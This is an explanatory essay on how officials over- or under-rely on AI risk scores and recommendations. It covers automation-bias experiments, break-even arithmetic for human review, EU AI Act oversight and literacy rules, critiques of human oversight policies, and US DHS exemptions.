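# Keeping officials' trust in AI outputs well judged: training individuals compared with institutional safeguards

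## How officials misjudge AI outputs, and how to measure it

Caseworkers, judges and clinicians increasingly have an AI system's risk score, recommendation or summary in front of them when they make decisions. Most of them are experts in their own work but not in AI, yet lawmakers rely on them to catch the system's mistakes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk systems because technical safeguards cannot remove every risk. Governments can try to make that oversight work by teaching each official about AI or by building checks into their offices.

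When someone reports suspected neglect to the child welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call screener records the allegation, looks up the family in county records and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that returns a score from 1 to 20. The screener then decides whether the call warrants an investigation. The office makes more than 80 such decisions a day. The model estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). If the score is 18 or higher and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of the number, and the software preselects an investigation. Supervisors can reverse that choice and regularly do.

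Allegheny County's public web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score more loosely, as the likelihood that a child will experience harm. Harm and removal by a court are different events, so a screener who confuses them will misread even a correctly calculated score.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output instead of checking it, even when other evidence contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that it persists with new AI tools. It can lead a screener to open an investigation because of a high-risk label, even though the county's own records show that the label rests on a mistake. This is a commission error. In an omission error, the screener lets a call go because the score is low and misses the danger the caller described.

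Algorithm aversion, the opposite error, is rejecting automated advice that is better than one's own judgement. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, link it to seeing an algorithm err, having no control over it and not knowing how it works. They also observe that research on automation bias has mostly looked at cockpits, control rooms and medical diagnosis, where a true answer exists and a person could in principle know it, while research on algorithm aversion has mostly looked at forecasts of what people will do. A child welfare screener's job involves both kinds of judgement, because the screener has to assess the family's present condition and forecast the child's next two years.

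Officials can also trust a system about the right amount on average but too much or too little in particular cases. Selective adherence means following automated advice mainly when it fits what one already believes, including stereotypes. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode (departed from) low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The pattern fits selective adherence, though one cannot tell from override rates what a judge believed. The aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on an output more when it is more likely to be right in the case at hand.

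Knowledge of AI might help with all of this, and it can be held by individuals or by institutions. Individual literacy is what a single official knows about how an AI system works and fails. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) restates the usual definition, by Long and Magerko, as the competencies that let a person evaluate AI critically, communicate and collaborate with it, and use it as a tool. Institutional literacy is the same knowledge held in an organisation's procedures, records, roles and tests, so that it does not depend on who is on duty. One can exist without the other. *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (2025) reports that staff members' interest in AI does not imply that their organisation can use it responsibly.

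Allegheny County has tried both training and structural measures, meaning changes to the workflow, interface or rules. It trained its screeners, but when researchers interviewed them, the screeners did not know which data went into the score or how the model weighted it, and some reran the tool with slightly different inputs to find out. The preselected investigation is a structural measure that works the same way whatever the screener knows. Not all structural measures encourage doubt, since this one pushes the screener towards the AI output.

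### An experiment with an unreliable assistant

Much of the early evidence on automation bias comes from simulated flight. In *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka tested 80 undergraduates individually on a computer task that imitated cockpit monitoring. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when the aircraft passed a point on the map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered the red. The students faced 100 events over eight trials of just over eight minutes each.

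Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka told them that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid gave no prompt for six events and gave a directive that the instruments contradicted for six others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Although the correct reading was on the screen, those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and 23% of them followed all six. In a further experiment by Skitka, adding a second crew member did not reduce either kind of error.

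Overestimating the aid's reliability cannot explain these results. The students put it at about 81%, both for announcing events and for giving correct directives, when the true figure for each was 94%. They expected the aid to fail more often than it did, yet still relied on it. Students who thought it gave more wrong directives did make fewer omission errors (a correlation of −0.35) and fewer commission errors (−0.44). But the cause could run either way, since students who kept checking the gauges would also have caught more of the aid's mistakes. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors.

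These participants were students working for course credit while also doing a joystick task, so their position differs from that of a screener who reads one file at a time. But newer evidence points the same way on effort. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and those with more favourable attitudes towards AI also corrected fewer.

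Despite their errors, Skitka's students who had the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those who worked alone. The aid helped more on the 88 events where it was right than it hurt on the 12 where it was wrong. A count of automation-bias errors is therefore not enough to decide whether an office should use the system, or whether the person checking it is doing any good. The second question requires a different comparison.

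### When review does more good than harm

That comparison sets the AI output plus a human review against the AI output alone. For a yes-or-no decision, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Official follows the AI | Official overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Correct decision | The official adds an error |
| **AI is wrong** | The AI's error stands | The official corrects an error |

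Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call accepting a wrong AI output over-reliance and rejecting a correct one under-reliance. Public debate about oversight focuses on over-reliance. Under-reliance can do as much harm, and it is easy to overlook because it looks like diligence.

Three quantities decide the balance. Let e be the AI's error rate, h the share of wrong advice that the official corrects, and f the share of right advice that the official overrides. Without review, the error rate is simply e. With review, the AI errors that survive amount to e × (1 − h), and the official adds (1 − e) × f new ones. Review therefore lowers the total only if

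e × h > (1 − e) × f

An official who corrects most of an AI system's errors can still make decisions worse overall by overriding a small share of its correct outputs. Suppose the system is wrong in 5% of 1,000 cases, and the official corrects 60% of the wrong outputs and overrides 5% of the right ones. The official then fixes 30 of the 50 wrong outputs but introduces about 48 errors among the 950 right ones. That leaves about 68 errors, compared with 50 from the AI alone.

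The test gets harder to pass as the AI improves, because a better system leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. Here is the same official with systems of different quality:

| AI error rate | Errors corrected per 1,000 | Errors added per 1,000 | Net effect of review | Ratio of h to f needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 40 | 80 fewer errors | 4 |
| 10% | 60 | 45 | 15 fewer errors | 9 |
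| 5% | 30 | 48 | 18 more errors | 19 |
| 1% | 6 | 50 | 44 more errors | 99 |

For this official, review is no longer worthwhile once the AI's error rate falls below about 7.7%. The table overstates the value of review when errors are rare, because it holds h at 60% throughout, even though people find rare errors harder to spot.

The arithmetic assumes that the decision has only two options, so that overriding a wrong output always produces the right answer. A clinician choosing among ten diagnoses can replace one wrong answer with another, so only overrides that reach the right diagnosis should count towards h. The arithmetic also assumes that all errors are equally serious, but a child welfare office might consider it far worse to leave a child in danger than to investigate a family needlessly. In the worked example, the review would pass if each corrected error counted for more than about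 1.6 added ones. An office that considers one kind of error much worse can run the test separately on cases where the AI recommends an investigation and cases where it recommends none, with its own weights for each.

In Skitka's figures, the aid was wrong on 12 of every 100 events, and the students responded correctly to 5.64 of those. They failed to respond correctly to 4.97 of the 88 events where the aid was right, probably in some cases by mistake rather than because they disagreed with it. By this rough calculation, they got about two-thirds of an event more right per 100 than if they had always followed the aid.

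In a much larger body of data, people more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with about 41,800 decisions, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. In 21% of cases it was right and contradicted the person's own judgement, and people adopted its advice in only 34% of those cases. In 13% of cases it was wrong and contradicted them, and they rejected its advice in 80% of those cases. Assuming people kept their answer whenever the AI agreed with it, they corrected about 10 AI errors per 100 decisions and added about 14 of their own. Results varied, and in some datasets people with advice were more accurate than the AI. Many participants were laypeople, though the data include dermatologists and endoscopists.

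The test gives a definite meaning to "meaningful oversight", a phrase that regulators use freely. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), defines it as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, as opposed to a formality. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they warn that overseers can introduce errors of their own. In terms of the four outcomes, oversight is meaningful when overseers correct more AI errors than they add errors of their own, and have the time, information and authority to change the decision. Review may also serve other purposes, such as giving a citizen someone to hold responsible, which can justify a review that fails the test even though they do not make its decisions more accurate.

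### Sensitivity and the override rate

How often officials override the AI is a poor measure of whether they are thinking for themselves, though managers often use it. The official in the worked example overrides about 78 outputs in 1,000, of which 30 are wrong and 48 are right, and so raises the number of errors from 50 to about 68. A colleague who also overrides about 78, but catches 48 of the 50 wrong outputs and changes only 30 right ones, would cut errors to about 32.

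They differ in sensitivity, which is how much more often an official overrides wrong advice (h) than right advice (f). An official who overrode at random would have no sensitivity, because h and f would be equal. Those overrides would do net harm with any system that is right more than half the time.

Signal detection theory, a psychological method for describing how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the two quantities formally. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied it to human oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses it to separate sensitivity from the amount of evidence a person requires before deciding. The standard measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(h) − z(f), where z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. The official in the worked example has a d′ of about 1.9, and the colleague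 has a d′ of about 3.6.

The theory also indicates how strong the evidence should be before an official overrides the AI. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formula for people who check AI-assisted work, in which the best threshold depends on the ratio of true statements to errors, adjusted for what each outcome is worth. With an error rate of 5% and equal stakes, that ratio is 19, so the official should override only when the evidence in the file is at least 19 times as likely if the AI is wrong as if it is right.

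Suppose the official in the worked example adopted that rule without getting any better at telling good advice from bad. Under the theory's usual assumption of two normal curves of equal width, the official would correct only 27% of the wrong outputs but override just 0.6% of the right ones. Per 1,000 cases, the official would correct about 14 errors and add 6. Overriding less often would make the review mildly useful instead of harmful, although the official would catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. A general warning to be sceptical would probably do the opposite and raise both h and f.

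Whether people should override AI advice less often depends on the people and the system. Berger and colleagues found that their participants were poor at telling right advice from wrong and also followed advice too rarely. Skitka's students, by contrast, were too ready to follow a wrong directive.

Many published experiments cannot distinguish between these situations. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that attempted to measure appropriate reliance. Eight of them also reported how often people agreed with the AI, which does not show whether that agreement was warranted. Even a correct final decision is ambiguous, because the person may have weighed the advice well or may have already held the same view. For that reason, 20 of the 22 studies asked participants to decide before seeing the AI's answer and again afterwards. Twenty of the studies used laypeople, which limits what they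 can show about judges or doctors.

Researchers doing field studies also have difficulty establishing when the AI was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues could do so in Allegheny County because a technical fault had caused some scores to be miscalculated. At the time, a high score carried a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They overrode 34% of all labelled cases and 43% of those labelled by mistake, which is evidence that they were somewhat sensitive to the errors. "Wrong" here means only that the software computed the score incorrectly. For calls that screeners turn away, the county may never find out whether the child was in danger, because no investigator visits the family.

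## Three views on how to keep human oversight meaningful

Staff in Allegheny County let more than half of the mistaken labels stand. People who write about government AI draw different lessons from results like this. Some would teach staff more about the tool. Others would change the procedure so that a colleague checks each decision, the file includes the reasons for it, and the office measures how many mistakes get through. Critics of oversight laws doubt that either change would make case-by-case review work as lawmakers expect. They would instead scrutinize the agency's decision to adopt the tool.

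Most writers combine these views to some degree, and so does the EU's AI Act, which has one article on staff training and another on oversight.

### Train the official

The main reason to train people who use an AI system is that nobody can write a procedure for every way it might fail. Suppose a risk model draws on one county's records, and a caller reports a family that moved there last month. The score comes out low because the county has almost no records on the family. A rule could tell screeners to disregard the score for new arrivals, but only if someone had foreseen the problem. A screener who knows where the score comes from can recognize without a rule that it reflects missing records rather than a safe home. The same knowledge would also help if the county had accidentally merged two people's records.

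According to AI governance specialists in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, oversight depends on a person with enough "AI literacy, training and authority" to notice when something might be wrong. Authority matters because a trained screener who spots an empty file can do nothing about it if only a supervisor may depart from the score.

Officials can also apply their training to new tools. A warning built into one vendor's product disappears when the office changes vendors, but an official who has learned to ask what event a score predicts, which data went into it and whom those data leave out can ask the same questions about the next product. This matters more now that officials can paste a case file into a general-purpose chatbot, for which their office may have designed no checks.

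Only part of this knowledge carries over to new software, though. *AI literacy*, a guide for employers by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, suggests teaching in three stages. Staff first learn the basics of data and AI, then the technical aspects and specific risks of the systems their own organisation uses, and finally what their role requires. If an office changed its software, it would have to repeat much of the second stage but not the first.

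Supporters of training also disagree about what to teach. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) asks governments to pay for training in how people make decisions with AI, rather than in how to use the tool. A course on operating the tool could make a caseworker faster at accepting outputs but no better at judging them.

Article 4 of the AI Act, which covers AI literacy, has applied since 2 February 2025 to providers, which develop AI systems, and to deployers, which use them. Deployers include public bodies. The original wording, reproduced in DATUREX's *Art. 4 AI Act*, required both to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf.

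An amendment proposed in November 2025 would have replaced this mandatory duty, Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* reported. It was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, kept the duty binding but softened it. Their final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July.

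| | Original Article 4 | Article 4 since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What organisations must do | Take measures to ensure literacy, to their best extent | Take measures to support the development of literacy |
| Level that staff must reach | "Sufficient" | No guaranteed level for any individual |
| What public bodies must do | Nothing under this article | The Commission and member states must help organisations comply, and the Commission must publish practical examples |

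The change is smaller than it looks in one respect, because "to their best extent" already excused an organisation that tried and fell short. But under the old article, an inspector could check whether a benefits office's caseworkers knew enough for the system they used. Now the inspector can check only whether the office took suitable steps, given what its staff already know and whom the system affects.

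The European Union justified the change mainly by citing the burden on smaller companies and feedback that strict obligations do not suit every kind of provider and deployer. The softer duty also applies to courts and welfare ministries, though these reasons have little to do with them.

Organisations still have some reason to take training seriously. They do not need certificates, standard courses or an AI officer, but the Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if someone is harmed, and it advises them to keep records of what they did. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomed the outcome because the literacy duty survived, though AI Campus has an interest in that as a training body. Article 26 will require deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The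 amendments did not change that requirement, so it now supports the case for training more strongly than the article on literacy does.

The Act's definition of literacy also fits their argument loosely. The definition covers the skills and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. An official could have these and still be unable to tell whether an output is wrong.

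### Change the institution

Skitka's students followed most of their aid's wrong directives even though they knew it could fail. Because of results like these, many researchers think awareness of automation bias is a weak defence against it. If they are right, an office that wants fewer errors should arrange the work so that it depends less on each person's vigilance. A later section covers the trials that bear on whether training works better than a warning.

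Staff turnover adds to the argument for institutional safeguards. When a trained caseworker leaves, the office loses the benefit of the training and may have an untrained replacement for months. A rule requiring a second signature to close a case works from the replacement's first day.

An office can also test a procedure by comparing error rates before and after a change, or by running two versions side by side, which it can rarely do with a person's understanding. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests under the AI Act, from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works in a given high-risk use. A checklist can confirm that the software has an override button, but only an experiment can establish whether officials press it in the right cases.

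Some faults do not show up in any single case file. Mackler (2026), in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, describes the Hurricane Score, which US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used to estimate whether people it was monitoring in the community would abscond. One of its inputs was how closely the agency was already monitoring the person. Closer monitoring raised the score, which could justify even closer monitoring. An officer reviewing one case would see a high score next to a record of intensive supervision, and each would seem to confirm the other. Someone would have to examine the model or follow many cases over time to find the loop. ICE has since retired the tool.

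#### The EDPS on mistaken assumptions

The EDPS's 2025 paper on human oversight lists several assumptions it considers too optimistic, including that a system will hand control to a person when it meets an unusual case. Many systems have no mechanism for doing so, even when they register high uncertainty. The paper gives the example of a welfare system that receives income records conflicting with what the applicant declared. The EDPS wants the software to stop and alert a caseworker, rather than rely on someone to notice the conflict unaided. It says that operators' awareness of a system's limits is not enough, and that the system itself needs safeguards against being used beyond them.

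Another mistaken assumption is that operators have real authority to disagree. They may fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves right, or feel unqualified to challenge a system that handles specialised data. The EDPS cites the algorithm that England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used to standardise grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, though that figure does not show how many grades were wrong. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, which shows that expertise is of little use without the power to act on it.

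The EDPS also argues that a decision can still be automated even if a person signs it. In Durham, police officers used a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the score. Frequent agreement alone does not show that they deferred too much, but the EDPS's proposed remedy applies whether or not they did. Where operators rely heavily on recommendations, it wants the deployer to presume that the system is in effect deciding by itself, and to supervise it accordingly.

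This presumption lets the institution act without having to prove that a particular caseworker stopped thinking. Heavy reliance on the AI is enough to require a closer look, for instance at whether the interface encourages caseworkers to question the output.

#### Article 14 and the two-person check

Article 14 of the AI Act is the main legal expression of this approach, although much of it also concerns knowledge. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers may build safeguards into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The safeguards must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context.

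The Act requires that the people in charge of oversight be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The Act thus treats awareness of the bias as part of the protection against it, an assumption that supporters of structural measures doubt.

Its most concrete structural measure concerns remote biometric identification, in which software compares, for example, a face on camera with a database of faces. Because a false match can have serious consequences for the wrong person, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

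The requirement has weaknesses as a safeguard. Its explanatory recital, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two people to be the system's operator, so the Act does not require two outside checkers. "Separately" suggests that each must make their own judgement, but the article does not specify whether the second person may first see the other's conclusion. EU or national law can also remove the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate there. In these fields, a false match could deprive someone of their liberty or their right to stay in the country.

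None of this is binding yet. The July 2026 amendments kept the wording of Article 14 but postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as follows.

| Kind of system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as certain uses in public administration | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
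| High-risk systems for public authorities that were already on the market or in use when the rules began to apply | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The Annex III rules would otherwise have started on 2 August 2026. The last row matters most to many caseworkers. An older system normally comes under the rules only after a significant change in its design, but providers and public authorities must make systems intended for public use comply by 2030 even without such a change. For medical devices and similar products, the Commission may limit specific requirements, including those on oversight, where other EU law gives at least equal protection.

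One reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest. Until the others appear, providers have little official guidance on what effective oversight looks like in practice.

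#### Audits and written reasons

Mackler asks for documented standards for human review, consequences for agencies that fail to meet them, and independent audits, partly because of the volume of material involved. ICE has planned a round-the-clock social media operation with nearly 30 contractors and has bought access to a platform that can analyse more than 8 billion posts a day. If the contractors shared those posts equally, each would have to read more than 9,000 a second over an eight-hour shift. They would presumably look only at posts that the software flags, so no one would check the rest.

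An ordinary office can also use its case software to record when a reviewer opens a file and when they approve the AI's recommendation. A reviewer who approves the recommendation 20 seconds after opening a 40-page file has not read it. An auditor could have someone else decide such cases afresh and see whether the quick approvals contain more mistakes than the rest. The auditor can use timing to choose which cases to check, but timing proves little on its own, since some cases are easy and a reviewer who knows about the timing can leave a file open without reading it.

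Written reasons would give the auditor more to examine. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, notes that some agencies already require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides, and lists both among the measures that researchers should evaluate. But a rule that covers only overrides makes disagreeing with the algorithm more work than agreeing, and extra work discouraged corrections in the annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe. An office worried about automation bias would do better to ask for a short reason for every decision, though one more concerned about careless overrides might want only overrides to take the extra effort.

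Efficiency targets can defeat all of these measures. Spatola reports experimental work in which people relied more over time on AI assistance that gave direct answers, and then became less able to detect even obvious errors in its guidance. An agency might judge such a system a success in its first months because cases move faster. Spatola therefore wants agencies to test whether staff can still detect failures after repeated exposure, and to monitor over-reliance once the system is in use. Without such tests, review can become "procedural theater", a step in the workflow that is too superficial to protect anyone.

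### Do not make human review the main safeguard

Green regards that outcome as the norm. Green examined 41 policy documents that prescribe or recommend human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk assessment in US criminal justice and in Allegheny County. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for human input to be "meaningful".

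Green criticizes all three approaches. A ban on solely automated decisions has no effect where a person already signs the decision, as is usual in courts and child welfare. Elsewhere, an agency can comply by having someone approve decisions without real review. Discretion helps only if people override the outputs they should, and most of the research Green reviews suggests they do not. The policies that call for meaningful oversight do not define it, but they imply that officials must be free to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. Officials in high-stakes fields are mostly free to disagree already. Explanations of an algorithm's output can lead people to trust it more even when it is wrong. Automation bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify outputs.

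The problem behind these findings is that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff do, and then ask the same staff to judge the predictions. Green calls this one of the "ironies of automation", a phrase from a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Oversight can still work in some cases, because a screener who forecasts worse than the model on average may have information it lacks, such as what the caller has just said. The screener has to recognise when that information outweighs the score, which is a narrower task than predicting better than the model overall.

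#### How oversight can protect a bad tool

Green's second criticism is that human review makes flawed tools acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, when sentencing. The court acknowledged doubts about the score's accuracy and fairness, but relied on judges' discretion to address them. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this reasoning circular, because there is no point in showing judges a score that may not change a sentence, and if it may, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

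Human review can also shift blame onto the people who use a system. After Detroit police arrested a man based on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies behind the technology also blamed the operators. The chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the detectives could have done better, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to deploy such a system.

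The Detroit case shows a limit of the break-even test in the previous section. The test compares reviewed decisions with the AI output alone, so almost any review of a system as poor as Detroit's would pass. An agency cannot use the test to decide whether to have the system at all. Suppose a tool is wrong in 25% of cases, officials who review its output are wrong in 18%, and the same officials working without it are wrong in 15%. The review corrects many errors, but the agency would make better decisions without the tool.

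It is harder to establish how far oversight rules cause agencies to adopt bad tools. Green shows that officials and vendors cite human review when they defend their systems, but an agency without that defence might have found another.

#### Green's two-stage proposal

Green's remedy is institutional oversight, meaning control over the decision to adopt an algorithm. It is more demanding than building better checks into an office's workflow, and it has two stages.

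1. The agency writes a justification for using the algorithm in a high-stakes decision. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, suits the decision badly or is untrustworthy, the agency must not use it, even with a human reviewer. If the agency plans to rely on human oversight, it must present empirical evidence that the oversight works and that the algorithm improves the decisions people make.
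2. The agency publishes the justification. It may not use the algorithm until the public has reviewed the justification and approved it through a democratic process.

Green's proposal reverses the burden of proof by requiring an agency to have evidence that human oversight works before it starts using a tool. Under most of the policies that Green surveyed, an agency may use a tool as long as a person reviews its output before a decision is made, and critics have to show that this review is failing.

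An agency could obtain some of that evidence by giving staff past cases with known outcomes and comparing their decisions with and without the tool. In child welfare, however, the true answer often stays unknown, as with the calls that Allegheny County turns away. Staff who know they are in a trial may also check more carefully than they will in routine work a year later. The evidence at adoption would therefore probably make the oversight look better than it is, and the agency would need to repeat the test once the tool is in use. Public approval also has limits, since voters or their representatives could approve a tool that treats an unpopular minority badly.

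Green does not want to ban government algorithms or leave decisions to them. Green leaves open how good human oversight could become and names some promising designs, such as asking officials for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. The disagreement with supporters of structural measures is partly about timing. They want to improve the review in offices that already use AI, whereas Green wants proof that the review works before an office starts using AI.

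#### Narrowing discretion instead

The same evidence of poor overrides can also support the opposite remedy, restricting overrides. Studies of US courts suggest that judges often depart from risk tools in harmful ways, as a later section discusses. If officials' overrides make decisions worse, an agency could allow them only on listed grounds, require a supervisor's consent, or act on the tool's output automatically in routine cases.

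The case for this depends on consistency as much as accuracy. Two families in the same situation should get the same answer whichever screener picks up the phone. Some studies that Green cites find that algorithms predict outcomes more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. The break-even test strengthens the case because it gets harder to pass as the system improves.

The opposing principle is that government should respond to individual people's circumstances, including those that nobody put into the model. A pretrial risk tool predicts future conduct but does not capture everything a judge has to balance, so an override may look like an error by the tool's measure when the judge has rightly given weight to something else. An agency that narrows discretion therefore needs to know whether officials are predicting badly or pursuing a legitimate aim that the tool omits.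 Green would change or drop a tool with such an omission, and does not trust either overrides or automatic decisions to make up for it.

#### The Department of Homeland Security's exemptions

In 2026 critics accused the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) of using human involvement to keep AI tools out of the most strictly regulated category, which the US calls "high-impact" and commentators often call "high-risk". An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office applies the "high-impact" label to any system whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess and monitor their effects, train their operators, and give affected people a way to appeal. The memo presumes that certain uses, including many in law enforcement, are high-impact, but agency officials can decide that a particular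 use is not.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has often decided that AI uses presumed to be high-impact are not. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), the department's January inventory listed 51 active uses as high-impact, 108 as not, and a further 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". Many of those 46 were at ICE and at Customs and Border Protection. One was ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps deportation officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS reasoned that ELITE's outputs are only standardised address data and are not a principal basis for decisions.

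Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that this reasoning depends on the myth that people can review an AI output and then act without its influence. Froude, an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, uses the example of border surveillance towers, whose software alerts agents when it detects what is likely a person. DHS does not consider the towers high-impact because the AI "merely alerts" agents to items it was trained to detect. But agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go, and nobody reviews what the software does not flag.

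The towers are a stronger example than a tool that tidies up addresses. But Froude describes DHS's justification as human review of every output, which goes further than the published reasons support. The reasons quoted for ELITE and the towers concern the modest role of the output. The explicit appeal to human review is easier to document under the Biden administration's earlier rules, when Just Security reported that DHS had classed some uses as not affecting rights because a person reviews the output. Still, the two arguments lead to the same result, because an agency can always describe software as mere support if a person makes the final decision.

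Critics can reply that the memo refers to "a" rather than "the" principal basis, so an output can qualify even when an officer's own judgement also matters. An agency that took this wording seriously would have to ask how often officers would have acted differently without the output, which it could test.

FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that in July DHS gave one airport screening tool the high-impact label. But DHS removed the label from a Customs and Border Protection identity app without giving a reason, and deleted the risk information it had published for the app.

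Losing the label matters to supporters of all three views because the label triggers staff training, monitoring and testing before use. An agency that avoids the label by relying on its officers' judgement also avoids the duty to prepare them to exercise that judgement. Under the EDPS's presumption, by contrast, heavy reliance on an output would bring more scrutiny. The EU also exempts Annex III uses that pose no significant risk, but the provider must document its assessment before the system goes on the market, and national authorities can ask to see it.

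### The facts in dispute

The benefit of any of these remedies depends first on how an agency's officials already respond to AI advice. Caseworkers, judges and clinicians have different information, different time pressures and different reasons to fear a mistake. If one group mostly follows wrong advice and another mostly rejects right advice, a single oversight rule will suit at most one of them.

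The case for training depends mainly on whether it helps officials tell correct AI outputs from incorrect ones or only makes them more suspicious of everything. Supporters also need to show that the benefit lasts beyond the course and carries over to unfamiliar tools, since portability is one of their main arguments. A course that worked for only a month on one system would be little more than a procedure the office had to keep repeating.

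The benefits of structural measures are also uncertain. A second reviewer may catch what the first missed, or may work less carefully because someone else has already looked (social loafing). Recording disagreements may help an office learn which overrides were right, or may only discourage officials from overriding. It is also unclear whether showing officials how uncertain an output is, or requiring them to decide before seeing it, helps them reject bad advice without rejecting good advice as well.

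Green's position depends on how officials with the tool perform compared with officials without it, which is the comparison agencies make least often. If some combination of training and checks reliably makes the assisted officials better, a good agency can pass Green's first stage. Better review would not justify using the tool if no combination does. Evidence cannot settle who should have the final say over adoption, because the public may not want its government to use a tool even if it improves accuracy.

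## Whether caseworkers defer to AI outputs

Caseworkers defer to AI outputs less than the cockpit experiments suggest. In most of the studies below, they trusted their own reading of the file over a score that contradicted it. The scores still influenced some decisions, mainly at the extremes of the scale. The clearest hint of automation bias comes from the "mandatory" labels that Allegheny County's software displayed by mistake.

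### Three experiments in the Netherlands

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three survey experiments with 2,854 participants in all. Each participant acted as a school board member choosing which two of three new teachers on trial contracts to keep. For each teacher, the participant saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. Participants were randomly assigned to read that either a machine learning algorithm or consultants had produced the scores.

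The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide whether to believe the score or the evaluation. The table shows how many dropped the lowest-scoring teacher.

| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (February 2020) | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 2 (March 2020) | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
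| 3 (February 2021) | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for automation bias by testing whether people follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert who gives the same advice. They found no sign of it in any of their three studies. Few participants followed either source. Someone choosing a teacher at random would have picked the lowest scorer a third of the time, so most participants were deliberately disregarding the score.

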